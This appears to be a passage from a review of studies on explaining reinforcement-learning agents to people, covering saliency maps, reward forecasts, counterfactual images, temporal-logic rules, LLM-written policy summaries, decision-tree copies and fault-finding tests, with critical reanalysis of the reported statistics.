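It may be unfair to judge either tool by how well it helps an untrained person assess an agent. Researchers first used reward decomposition to make agents learn faster, and only later to explain their decisions. Saliency maps are well suited to checking whether an agent relies on something it shouldn't, because the viewer only has to know which parts of the input influence the agent. Anderson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues added telltale pixels to a game's screen. The results suggested that saliency maps could help non-experts spot the agents that depended on these pixels.

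Huber and colleagues suggest that raw saliency maps may be better suited to debugging than to end users. Among participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research, those who saw selected clips with maps chose correctly an average of 2.5 times out of 3, compared with 1.6 for those who saw only the clips. But these averages come from groups of four and five people, so they only justify running a larger study.

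Reward bars can reveal errors in an agent's estimates. The agent in the tank game expected large penalties for attacking its own side, although after training it did so only when it had no other option. It had learned these estimates while it was still making random moves that sometimes hit friendly targets. Eight participants noticed the error. All of them had seen the bars, but they made up only 13% of the people who had.

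The same kind of display could expose the vacuum that mistakes the top of the stairs for ordinary floor. If falls had their own bar, the bars for driving on would show a buyer 15 points for dust and no penalty for falling. But the buyer would have to see the bars for that moment, which HIGHLIGHTS would leave out.

Both Anderson and colleagues and Huber and colleagues propose showing explanations only on request, to avoid overwhelming people. Neither team tested this. It would probably reduce mental effort, but people who are confident in a wrong interpretation of a clip may never ask for the explanation that would correct it.

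## Identifying what the agent is trying to achieve

An agent can behave sensibly in every clip a person sees and still be pursuing the wrong goal. The Ms. Pacman agent that Towers and colleagues rewarded for dying quickly usually heads for the ghosts. But when Pacman eats an energy pill, the ghosts turn blue for 500 time steps, and touching a blue ghost removes the ghost instead of costing a life. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), the doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment in more detail, describes how the agent keeps its distance during that time. Someone who saw only those moments would think the agent was playing carefully.

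Knowing the agent's goal helps people decide whether to release it, because they can better predict behaviour that the clips don't show. For example, an owner who knows that a robot vacuum is maximising the dust it collects could foresee that it might knock over a plant pot to collect the soil, while an owner who assumes it is trying to keep the floor clean could not.

### Four agents in one game

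Towers and colleagues trained four agents on the same game, each with a different reward, to test whether people can recognise an agent's goal. They call this task goal identification.

| Goal | Reward | How often it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 per dot | Every 2 to 3 steps |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each | Every 20 to 30 steps |
| Survive | +0.5 per step alive | Every step |
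| Lose a life | −0.5 per step alive | Every step |

A human player might have any of the first three goals. The researchers added the fourth because a useful explanation should also expose behaviour that makes no sense to a person.

Each question showed a still picture of the game and one tool's output about one agent, and participants picked the agent's goal from the list of four. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Combining 20 game situations, four agents and four tools gave 320 questions, and five of the 100 participants answered each one.

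Two of the tools look ahead. The first searches recordings of the agent's past play for a situation like the one in the picture and plays a clip of what the agent did next. The second forecasts the agent's rewards. It draws a bar for the reward that the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps, and a language model describes the pattern in a sentence. Reward decomposition splits a Q-value by source, whereas this tool splits it by time:

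$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{i=0}^{39} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{i} r_{t+i}\right] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \ge 40} \gamma^{i} r_{t+i}\Big]$$

where both expectations start from state $s$ and action $a$. Nobody can recover the separate terms from the total, so the agent has to learn them as separate outputs.

The other two tools deal only with the agent's next action. One states that action in words, and the other, SARFA, is a saliency map of what influenced it.

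### Which goals people recognised

The table gives the number of right answers for each goal, out of roughly 100, and the overall accuracy.

| Tool | Eat dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training clips | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 | 53.0% |
| Forecast rewards | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 | 34.9% |
| Next action in words | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 | 22.5% |

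Only the training clips clearly beat guessing for every goal. With them, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four questions right. With each of the other tools, between five and nine did, and about five would have done so by guessing.

The mistakes people made with the clips are easy to understand. They mistook the dot-eating agent for one that hunted pills and ghosts 46 times and recognised it 41 times. An agent clearing a corridor of dots will probably eat any energy pill in its way, so a short clip may fit both goals. When the agent was trying to lose a life, people answered 28 times that it was after pills and ghosts and 21 times that it was trying to survive. Such an agent looks as if it is hunting when it runs at a ghost and being cautious when it avoids a blue one.

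The forecasts worked mainly for the one goal with negative rewards, "lose a life", which people could recognise from the direction of the bars alone. Someone using only that clue could rule out "lose a life" for the other three agents and then guess among the three positive goals, with a one-in-three chance of being right. When participants saw forecasts for those three agents and named one of the positive goals, 89 of their 275 answers (32%) were correct.

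The pattern of the bars could also help identify each agent's goal. Judging by the reward schedules, 40 steps should show well over a dozen peaks for the agent that eats dots, one or two for the agent that hunts pills and ghosts, and level bars for the agent that tries to survive. Towers thinks that most participants lacked the technical knowledge to connect these patterns to the goals. One participant commented, "Hadn't got a clue how to read the charts". A short lesson might have helped, but the experiment did not test one.

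When people saw a description of the next action, they gave 46 right answers out of 100 for the "survive" agent, but they also answered "survive" about a third of the time for the other agents. They may simply have preferred to believe that an agent was trying to stay alive. The description also gave them little information about the agent's goal, because agents with different goals shared the same best move in nine of the 20 situations.

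With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People most often thought that the agent trying to eat dots was hunting pills and ghosts, that the agent hunting pills and ghosts was trying to survive, that the agent trying to survive was hunting pills and ghosts, and that the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues explain that a map works only if the agent relies on the features a person would consider important for its goal.

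That is plausible, but the evidence for a systematic error is thin. For the dot-eater, the leading wrong answer was ahead by only 30 to 27. The paper does not include a chi-squared test, but one run on its published counts gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the answers may not have depended on the agent at all. Overall accuracy was 22.5%, which is only about one standard error below guessing. It is less certain that the maps misled people than that they failed to inform them.

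### Spotting the agent that should not be released

A developer may not care whether an agent prefers dots to ghosts, as long as it isn't trying to lose. The published counts allow a rough test of whether people can tell when an agent is trying to lose, if the first three goals are treated as acceptable and answering "lose a life" is treated as rejecting the agent.

| Tool | Bad agent rejected | Acceptable agents accepted | Balanced accuracy |
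|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast rewards | 50% | 92% | 71% |
| Similar training clips | 45% | 90% | 67% |
| Next action in words | 26% | 80% | 53% |
| SARFA saliency map | 16% | 80% | 48% |

By this measure the forecasts do slightly better than the clips, but the difference could be due to chance. Even with the two best tools, people accepted the bad agent about half the time. A real developer would have a harder task, because they wouldn't have a list of four goals that included the bad one.

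The forecasts' result also depended on a reward that happened to suit them. For the vacuum that knocks over plant pots, the bars would show a lot of positive reward from future dust, but not that the dust would be soil from the pot.

### Acting only when sure

People who know when they are guessing can ask for another test before they act. Towers and colleagues collected a confidence rating with every answer, so we can check whether participants could tell when they were guessing. The table gives the accuracy at each confidence level, with the number of answers in brackets.

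| Confidence | Similar training clips | Forecast rewards | Next action in words | SARFA saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unconfident | 80.0% (5) | 56.2% (16) | 55.6% (9) | 21.4% (14) |
| Unconfident | 31.2% (32) | 30.6% (72) | 28.6% (42) | 16.9% (83) |
| Neutral | 48.9% (92) | 32.6% (132) | 28.7% (129) | 25.2% (115) |
| Confident | 55.9% (213) | 36.9% (149) | 29.7% (172) | 23.8% (143) |
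| Very confident | 60.3% (58) | 35.5% (31) | 20.8% (48) | 24.4% (45) |

With the training clips, accuracy rose with each level of confidence, apart from five "very unconfident" answers. With the description of the next action, confidence did not clearly predict accuracy. Of the 48 answers that people were surest of, only 10 (20.8%) were right, close to the 12 expected from guessing, and accuracy was almost flat across the three middle levels. Towers and colleagues conclude that accuracy with this tool fell as confidence rose, but these results are weak evidence of a decline.

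A developer might act on these answers, for instance by changing the reward to correct the goal they think the agent has. This table shows how many days of work they would gain or lose over 400 questions with each tool, assuming that acting on a right answer saves a day and acting on a wrong one wastes a day.

| Tool | Acts on every answer | Acts when confident or very confident | Acts only when very confident |
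|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training clips | +26 | +37 | +12 |
| Forecast rewards | −120 | −48 | −9 |
| Next action in words | −170 | −98 | −28 |
| SARFA saliency map | −218 | −98 | −23 |

With the clips, ignoring doubtful answers helps a little, but acting only on very confident answers is too strict because it discards most of the useful ones. With the other three tools, caution reduces the loss only because the developer acts less often, and never acting would be better still. If a mistake wasted three days instead of one, acting would be worthwhile only above 75% accuracy, and no tool reached that at any confidence level with more than five answers.

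Overall, people were confident or very confident in just over half of their wrong answers. Their ratings of the tools also didn't reliably reflect which tools helped them answer correctly. On average, they rated the clips highest for confidence, ease and understanding, and the description of the next action second. They rated the forecasts lowest on all three, although the forecasts led to more right answers than either the description or the saliency maps.

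### How much the comparison can show

The task suited some tools better than others. SARFA and the description of the next action cover only a single move, and a left turn can fit any of the four goals. Their scores therefore don't reliably measure how well they do what they were designed for, but they are a good reason not to use these tools alone to infer a goal.

Towers, who led the experiment, had also developed the two tools that did best. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the team reported that people disliked the forecasts and mostly couldn't read them. But the training clips were the only tool that showed the agent moving, and no participants watched ordinary clips of the same length for comparison. Random clips, or clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, might have worked just as well. The experiment supports showing people behaviour over time, but not necessarily this way of choosing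 the clips.

Four questions per tool are too few to tell which participants were good at the task. The averages are more reliable, since each tool received 400 answers. Even if one person's answers for the same tool have a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error is only about 5 or 6 percentage points. The results are much weaker evidence of how the tools would do with other agents, because the experiment had only one agent for each goal.

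The agents were also imperfect. Towers and colleagues suggest that stronger training methods and up to 200 million training steps, instead of the 10 million they used, might remove some moves that looked wrong for the agent's goal. That would probably make the goals easier to recognise. But developers often have to judge agents that still make mistakes, so a tool that works only with near-perfect agents would be of limited use.

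Some participants may not have tried very hard. Most took three to six minutes to answer all 16 questions, and those who took longer tended to do better (a correlation of 0.325). Towers and colleagues call this link weak, but with 100 people it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Experience with AI made no clear difference. The 39 people who reported some experience answered 33.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 36.2% for the other 61. Towers adds that people may treat a video game as play and may look more closely at an agent whose mistakes could hurt someone.

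A less obvious limit is the scoring. The correct answer was the reward the agent had trained on, but as *GANterfactual-RL* points out, a reward specifies an agent's goals only indirectly. A robot vacuum rewarded for collecting dust may have learned to drive to the kitchen if the dust was always there during training. A viewer who noticed this would lose the point, even though the observation is correct and important.

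### Changing the picture until the agent acts differently

Counterfactual images, which show what would make an agent act differently, can also reveal its goal. *GANterfactual-RL* gives the example of a Pacman agent that takes a detour to a pill. The agent may be avoiding a ghost, or it may not have recognised the shorter path. In an altered image without the ghost, the agent takes the direct route, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

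To make such pictures, the researchers recorded the agent's play and sorted the frames by the action it chose. They then trained a neural network, the generator, to turn a frame from one group into a frame that belongs in another. The generator learns by reducing the sum of three penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda_{cls}\,\mathcal{L}_{cls} + \lambda_{rec}\,\mathcal{L}_{rec}$$

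The first penalty is for pictures that don't look like the real game. The second applies when a separate network, trained to imitate the agent's choices, doesn't predict the intended action from the picture. The third applies when the generator can't turn the changed picture back into the original, which discourages irrelevant changes. The weights on the second and third penalties were $\lambda_{cls}=1$ and $\lambda_{rec}=10$.

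Because the second penalty relies on an imitation of the agent, the agent itself may not respond to an altered picture as intended. In tests on the study's three Pacman agents, between 46% and 59% of the altered pictures produced the intended action, compared with 20% to 28% for an older method.

One agent had trained on the ordinary game score, in which blue ghosts are worth the most. Another earned points only for energy pills, and the third earned a point for every step it avoided being caught. Participants saw five situations for each agent, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. One group saw only the situations and the agent's actions. Two other groups could also move a slider to turn each picture into an altered version, which the old method made for one group and the new method made for the other. All participants then picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent and could score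 up to 3 points.

| | No altered pictures | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| Strategy score (of 3) | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.65 |

People scored significantly higher with the new method than without altered pictures (p = 0.001) or with the old method (p = 0.038). Someone who picked one object other than Pacman at random for each agent would average 0.6, so people without altered pictures had learned very little.

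The real gain may be smaller. Each group began with 30 people, but seven were excluded from the group with the new method and none from the group without altered pictures. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the altered pictures, which could not apply to people who had none. The study may therefore have compared the more diligent members of one group with everyone in the other.

Understanding the strategies better did not help people choose the right agent for a given aim, either scoring more points or surviving longer. Neither kind of altered picture led to significantly better choices, and choices were slightly worse with the new method. People who had seen altered pictures were not more satisfied either, and some complained about visual flaws.

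The researchers suggest that participants didn't know the game well enough to judge which strategy would score more points. The agent rewarded for avoiding capture lasted about 6,490 steps on average but collected only 944 points, while the agent trained on the ordinary score lasted about 708 steps and collected 2,036. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will also score more, so someone could name both agents' goals correctly and still be wrong about which one would score higher.

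That explanation fits less well with a later experiment that reused the design. *RACCER* (2023) searches through the actions an agent could take from its current state, so the agent can reach the counterfactual states it produces. The study compared this method with GANterfactual-RL in a small grid, where an agent has to shoot a dragon and can either walk round a wall or take a penalty to chop it down. One agent preferred to avoid the penalty, and the other preferred the faster route. The 121 people left after exclusions all saw counterfactual states from one method or the other.

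People who saw the states from *RACCER* predicted the agents' next actions correctly 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the other group (p = 0.0185). When asked which agent they would choose to keep costs down and which to finish quickly, they were right only 53.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the other group. Neither result is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The two aims matched the agents' preferences, so participants could answer by remembering which agent went round the walls, without working out which strategy would work better.

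## Reading a written description of the policy instead of watching it

Clips and explanations of single decisions show an agent in particular situations, and viewers must infer what it would do in others. A written description can cover every situation. For example, "The vacuum never comes within 30 centimetres of the stairs" takes a few seconds to read and applies to every room, battery level and starting point, including those nobody has recorded. Formal rules and diagrams are appealing for the same reasons.

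But a clip, however badly chosen, is a recording of something the agent did, whereas a sentence about the agent can be false.

### One rule, read aloud

Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about how measurements may change over time. Engineers use such rules to limit what a robot may plan, and some programs learn them from examples of behaviour. Two of its symbols are $\mathbf{G}$ ("globally"), which means that a condition holds throughout a stretch of time, and $\mathbf{F}$ ("finally"), which means that it holds at least once during that time. A rule for the vacuum might be

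$$\phi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}(d_{\text{stairs}} > 0.3)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}(d_{\text{dock}} < 0.1)$$

Read aloud, this becomes "From minute 0 to minute 60, the vacuum is always more than 0.3 metres from the stairs, and at some moment in that hour it is less than 0.1 metres from its dock."

The rule guarantees only that the vacuum will avoid the stairs, though it sounds as if it also guarantees that the vacuum will return to its dock. A vacuum that starts at its dock meets the second condition at minute 0, so it can drive off, get stuck under the sofa and still satisfy the rule. Changing the second time window to [55,60] would exclude that run.

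Looking for such gaps is part of validation, which here means checking that the owner would accept every run the rule allows. This is harder than checking whether one run obeys the rule, because a single bad run among thousands of permitted ones makes the rule unsafe.

Rules that programs learn can be much harder to read. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) quotes one from earlier work. In words, the rule is that if $z$ stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then $v_y$ must stay at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490, and otherwise $y$ must drop below 10.54 at some time from 473 to 491. Every symbol has a definite meaning, but it is hard to tell whether a machine that obeys the rule is safe.

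### Capture the flag: would these rules keep the agent safe?

Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret such rules. None had tested the claim on anyone except its authors, so Siu's team ran a test with 62 adults recruited from a university's volunteer pool and from research groups that work on formal logic.

Participants saw a grid on which a blue agent had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red agents. They also saw a specification, a set of rules that limited the blue agent's plans, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or that it was invalid because some plans that satisfied it would lose. Each person judged 30 cases after a tutorial and practice questions with feedback.

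Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would score about 50%. At 67 cents per correct answer, that person would have earned about $10 in bonuses, compared with about $9 for the average participant.

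People judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but they were usually wrong about specifications that allowed the blue agent to lose, and this second effect was larger. Siu and colleagues call this affirmation bias, a tendency to approve a specification whether or not it deserves approval. They suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. For example, someone reading the vacuum's rule this way would picture the vacuum cleaning the hall and returning to its dock, see that the rule allows this, and never think of the sofa.

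For someone deciding whether to release an agent, this is the worse kind of error. But the scoring was strict. If a participant rejected a losing specification because they thought no plan could satisfy it, their answer was marked wrong, even though they would have made the right decision about release. People might therefore score higher than 45% if they were asked only whether to accept or refuse.

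### Expertise, format and practice

People more familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such logic, did somewhat better, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation of 0.28). Only 13 of the 62 participants counted as familiar, even though the researchers had invited experts. These 13 were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues point out that experts mostly write specifications or build systems that use them, and may have little practice looking for ways to break them.

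The notation was not the main obstacle, since accuracy did not differ significantly whether participants saw the raw formula, an English translation with one condition per line, or a decision tree. They preferred the English. Longer or more deeply nested specifications did not significantly reduce accuracy either, although all of them were short compared with what most real robots would need.

Siu and colleagues suggested better training and showing example runs alongside the specifications. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Siu also worked on, tested a similar approach. In a new grid game, an agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. One group judged the specifications as before. A second group first steered the agent around the grid to create runs that the specification allowed. Finding an allowed run that lost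 proved the specification invalid. A third group did the same and received feedback on their runs.

Accuracy averaged 65% (standard deviation 15 points), and the three groups did not differ significantly. The rise from 45% does not show that people got better at the task, because the game had changed and, if participants only had to choose between "valid" and "invalid", guessing would score 50% instead of 33%. Hurley and colleagues conclude that making people work through examples may increase their engagement without improving their judgement.

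A computer can also supply the examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which translates dangerous driving situations into temporal logic, describes a tool called STL Debugger that generates examples from a user's formula. The user often discovers from these examples that the formula doesn't mean what they intended, and revises it. The researchers found this useful for their own formulas, even though they had backgrounds in logic. This is their experience rather than a measurement, but it suggests that reading a formula carefully is not enough even for specialists.

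In both grid games, a computer could have found the right answer without human help, because the researchers had defined winning exactly. They used winning as a stand-in for wishes that are harder to define, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". People are most needed to judge rules against wishes like this, but researchers would also find it harder to establish the right answer for them.

### Letting a language model describe the agent

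Ordinary prose is easier to read than temporal logic, and a language model can produce it automatically. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, developed a method that does this in four steps:

1. Record 50 runs of the agent.
2. Use fixed templates to turn what the agent sees and does at each step into sentences.
3. Give the whole log to a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, with a description of the task and instructions to look for patterns, and generate ten summaries.
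4. Measure how similar the ten are in meaning and keep one of middling typicality, because the most typical summary tends to be vague and the least typical one too specific.

The user study used a small grid world where an agent has to find a key and open a door. One agent could see everything in front of it and opened the door in 93% of runs. A short-sighted agent, which saw only a 3 × 3 area, succeeded in 77%. A third acted at random and never succeeded.

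The 192 participants first watched two minutes of one agent's play, either the far-sighted or the short-sighted one. They then rated a written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS video of that agent. The text got higher ratings on all eight questions, including those on accuracy and usefulness, and 75.5% of participants thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. But participants had already watched the agent play, so the video showed them more of what they had seen. The result therefore supports adding text to a video more strongly than replacing the video with text.

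In the second task, participants saw either written summaries or HIGHLIGHTS videos. For each of the three agents, they had to pick which of three short clips showed the agent in the summary, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Participants did better than guessing with both kinds of summary, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two for any of the agents (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). This doesn't show that the summaries were equally good, because the largest difference had an odds ratio of 0.58, equivalent to the gap between 70% and 58% correct, and a study of this size could easily miss a difference that large. For the short-sighted agent, participants who read the text were significantly more confident than those who watched the video (p = 0.0008), but not significantly more accurate.

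Matching is useful for testing whether a summary is specific enough to tell agents apart, but it is a poor test of whether people can decide about deployment. Someone could recognise the short-sighted agent from reading that it follows the right-hand wall, and never consider that it fails in almost a quarter of its runs. The clips also showed the agent doing what the summary described, whereas someone deciding whether to deploy it has to judge runs that nobody has seen. A more direct test would give people the summary alone and ask how many of the next 100 doors the agent will open, or whether they would accept the agent.

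### Mistakes in a summary that people liked

Admoni and colleagues checked the language model's summaries with six graduate students who train reinforcement-learning agents. Each student watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote their own description. The summaries covered 81% of the students' points, counting partial matches as half. The students then judged the points in the summaries that they had not made. On the same scale, 82% of all the summaries' points counted as correct.

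The students could only compare the text with what they had seen in the videos, so these scores measure agreement between two descriptions, which could both be wrong about the policy. The published summary of the far-sighted agent contains errors that anyone with the researchers' records can find:

| Claim in the summary | Facts in the paper |
|---|---|
| The analysis covers 70 runs | The researchers logged 50 per agent; 70 is the maximum number of steps in a run |
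| The agent sees only a short distance and has to move closer to detect distant objects | It sees every square in the half of the grid in front of it |
| A wider field of vision might improve its results | It already has one |
| No figure for how often it fails | It failed in 7% of 500 test runs |

The prompt may have caused the mistake about the agent's field of vision. It included an instruction to work out what the agent can see, "considering it may not see the entire grid". A developer who trusted the summary could waste days improving the agent's field of vision.

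The missing failure rate matters even more for deciding whether to release the agent. If the agent fails in 7% of runs, there is a 97% chance that a log of 50 runs contains at least one failure. The prompt also asked for success rates. Counting the successes in the log would have taken one line of code, and inserting the result into the text automatically would have prevented a made-up figure.

These errors fit Milani and colleagues' warning that generated explanations can be plausible without being valid. Participants had little chance of noticing them. One praised the text because "it describes information that isn't visible in the video", but a viewer can't check such information. Admoni and colleagues propose attaching a clip to each pattern the model describes so readers could check at least some of the claims, but they have not tested this with users.

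### Teams of agents

Text and diagrams have a further advantage when several agents work together, because a viewer can't easily follow nine robots in a video. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) studied teams in which each agent decides for itself and sees only what is nearby. Its method summarises a run as a Hasse diagram. Each box is a completed task, labelled with the agents that did it, and an arrow from one box to another means the first task came before the second. If no chain of arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown.

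The comparison display had a separate flowchart for each agent, with that agent's most likely sequence of tasks highlighted. Boggess and colleagues warn that this may mislead people, because the most likely sequence for each agent may not be what the team is most likely to do. Suppose that two vacuums each start in either the kitchen or the hall:

| Where the vacuums start | Share of runs |
|---|---|
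| First in the kitchen, second in the hall | 45% |
| First in the hall, second in the kitchen | 45% |
| Both in the kitchen | 10% |

Each vacuum starts in the kitchen in 55% of runs, so separate flowcharts would correctly highlight the kitchen for both. A reader who combined the flowcharts would expect the vacuums to get in each other's way, but they split up in 90% of runs.

Twenty people recruited through university mailing lists used both displays. With each, they answered six questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. They got 4.25 right on average with the new method and 3.1 with the flowcharts (p ≤ 0.01). They rated the new method as more complete, but not significantly better on any of the other six measures, such as understanding or trust.

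The new display converted the diagrams into a table of who does what and a list of rules about order, and it showed the three most frequent plans from 100 runs with their likelihoods. The improvement may therefore come from the table and the likelihoods as much as from the diagrams.

Showing three plans works only if a few plans account for most runs. In the largest search-and-rescue test, with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so three diagrams would describe 3% of the runs. A diagram also shows only completed tasks, so if the robots never reach one of the victims, the reader has to notice that the box for that rescue is missing.

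In a second study, 21 people predicted the behaviour of a team of four robots from written answers to "when", "why not" and "what next" queries. The new answers separated what must happen from what may happen, while the comparison answers listed only what must happen. People made much better predictions with the new answers and rated them higher on all seven scales. Stating the uncertainty did not slow them down. No one in either study was asked whether the team was good enough to use.

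### Following a simplified copy

Anyone can follow a decision tree from the first question to an action, which makes it appealing. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) recorded what several game-playing agents did, trained trees to imitate them and tested one tree for Ms. Pacman on 50 people. Participants answered four questions about which action the tree would lead to, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

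A network had first reduced the screen to 16 numerical features without names. In one question, feature 2 was 6909.615, feature 4 was 2007.798 and feature 12 was 15111.683. Participants only had to compare these numbers with the thresholds in the tree. Someone could answer all four questions correctly without knowing whether Pacman was running towards a ghost or away from it, let alone whether she played well.

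The study also can't show that people understood the tree published with it. That tree first tests feature 13, but the questions participants answered gave no value for it. The features in those questions match the tree in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work that used an older method. Participants therefore seem to have read the earlier tree, not the one the performance figures describe.

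The researchers reported their results only as charts and had no comparison group. They scored answers against the tree rather than the network, so a participant could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about the agent. A high trust rating would be just as hard to interpret, because participants rated a copy of the agent without learning how well either one played.

### When the copy and the agent part ways

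The usual measure of a copy's fidelity is the share of tested states in which it chooses the same action as the original:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbb{1}\{\hat{\pi}(s)=\pi(s)\}$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the copy, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $S$ is the set of tested states, and each term is 1 if the two actions agree and 0 if they don't. This average hides rare disagreements in the same way that an average score hides rare failures. Suppose that a tree turns back at the top of the stairs while the vacuum's network drives on, and that they agree everywhere else. If one state in a thousand is at the stairs, fidelity is 99.9%, and the one line of the tree that matters most is false.

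Qian and colleagues also let the copies play and compared their reward with the original agent's. Besides trees, they tried logistic regression, which uses weighted sums of the features to give each action a probability, and linear regression, which calculates a single weighted sum and rounds it to the number of an action. PPO, DQN and A2C are methods for training the original agents. In Lunar Lander, the agent must land a spacecraft gently.

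| Original agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman, PPO | About 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pacman, DQN | About 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |

For the DQN agent in Lunar Lander, the tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of states but earned less than half as much reward. Logistic regression agreed with the network in only 73% of states but earned about twice as much as it did. People would probably underrate the agent if they judged it by the tree and overrate it if they judged it by the logistic regression. Small differences can add up because each action affects which states come next. Linear regression's errors accumulated over a run until the spacecraft crashed.

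High fidelity doesn't mean the agent is good, either. The Ms. Pacman agent trained with A2C took the same action in every state, so its tree was a single box, "always action 8", and matched the agent perfectly. The description was very useful here, since nobody who read it would release the agent. A viewer would have had to watch several clips to be as sure that the agent was bad.

A developer could avoid the problem of fidelity by deploying the tree instead of the network. For Ms. Pacman, this would reduce the reward very little. But the published trees are cut to three levels for readability, while the scores belong to the full trees, so a reader of the short version would still be studying an approximation of the deployed policy. Participants would also need to understand the features in the rules. Lunar Lander would suit such a test better than Ms. Pacman because its trees use quantities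 such as the speed of descent, so readers could judge whether they agree with a rule as well as follow it.

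## Finding an agent's faults, and whether developers do it better than lay people

A buyer who doubts that a robot vacuum is safe can choose another one, but its developer has to find out what goes wrong, when and why. To test how well people do this, researchers plant faults, because nobody has a complete list of the faults a real agent already has. They then count how many planted faults people catch and how often people report a fault where there is none. The second count is needed because someone who flags every move will catch every fault without helping the developer locate any of them.

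### Ways to plant a fault

Researchers can interfere with the agent's decisions, with the agent itself or with its surroundings. The vacuum examples are added for illustration.

| What researchers change | For the vacuum | What participants have to find |
|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | At ten moments, a program turns it left when its policy would turn right | The ten moments |
| The whole agent | Someone damages its neural network | The damaged agent, or an order from best to worst |
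| The agent, after a trigger | It cleans normally until it meets a blue rug, then a second policy takes over | The blue rug |
| The surroundings | Someone moves the dock to another room | The moved dock |

In *ASQ-IT* (2023) and its later version, *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants looked for the event that made a driving agent switch from behaving normally to trying to hit other cars. They first ruled out wrong explanations, then came up with one of their own, and finally checked it. This is close to what a developer does after a strange crash report, but the comparison was small, with eight people using an interactive tool and five using HIGHLIGHTS.

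A simpler test is to show people a faulty agent and a sound one and ask which is faulty. In the Space Invaders study in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, participants could also answer that they couldn't tell. They answered once after watching both agents play and again after seeing explanations, so the researchers could distinguish what people learned from the explanations and what they had already noticed.

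### Seven developers and 70 overridden decisions

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, asked seven developers of reinforcement-learning agents (four engineers, two graduate students and a professor) to look for abnormal behaviour in a driving simulator and in small StarCraft II battles. In each task, the researchers had overridden the agent's decisions at 10 time steps.

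The team's tool, LangXRL, hides one object at a time from the agent and measures how much the probabilities of its actions change. It then fills in a sentence with what the agent observed, what it did and what the action achieved, for example that the agent saw a pedestrian moving right and braked to avoid them. Users can also edit what the agent observed and see whether it acts differently. The comparison tool, which had learned from explanations written by people, gave only plain text.

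With LangXRL, the developers made 94 reports in the driving task:

| Reported decisions | Number |
|---|---|
| Planted by the researchers | 61 (of a possible 70) |
| Not planted, but judged abnormal by other practitioners | 27 |
| Not planted, and judged normal | 6 |

Participants caught 87.1% of the planted faults with LangXRL and 66.2% with the other tool. Wu and colleagues give the share of mistaken reports as 18.2% with LangXRL and 30.7% with the other tool. But the 18.2% is six mistakes out of the 33 reports of unplanted faults. The paper defines the share as a fraction of all reported decisions, which would make it 6.4%. Wu and colleagues describe the StarCraft results as similar.

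Seven people are too few for a precise estimate. It is also unclear how the 66.2% was calculated. It can't be a share of 70 faults, because 46 would be 65.7% and 47 would be 67.1%. Every developer used both tools, but the paper doesn't report which they used first or whether the planted moments differed between the two. LangXRL also had an interactive display that the other tool lacked, so its explanations may not be the only reason it did better.

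A bigger problem is that overridden decisions may be unusually easy to catch. LangXRL bases its explanations on the agent's policy, but a planted action doesn't come from that policy, so the explanation and the action will often conflict. One participant described using this clue, reasoning that something must have gone wrong if the tool highlighted a unit's low health and the unit attacked anyway. A natural fault comes from the policy itself, so it may produce no such conflict. The vacuum that mistakes the top of the stairs for ordinary floor would drive on, and an accurate explanation would be that it was heading for dust. Developers might therefore catch far fewer than 87% of natural faults.

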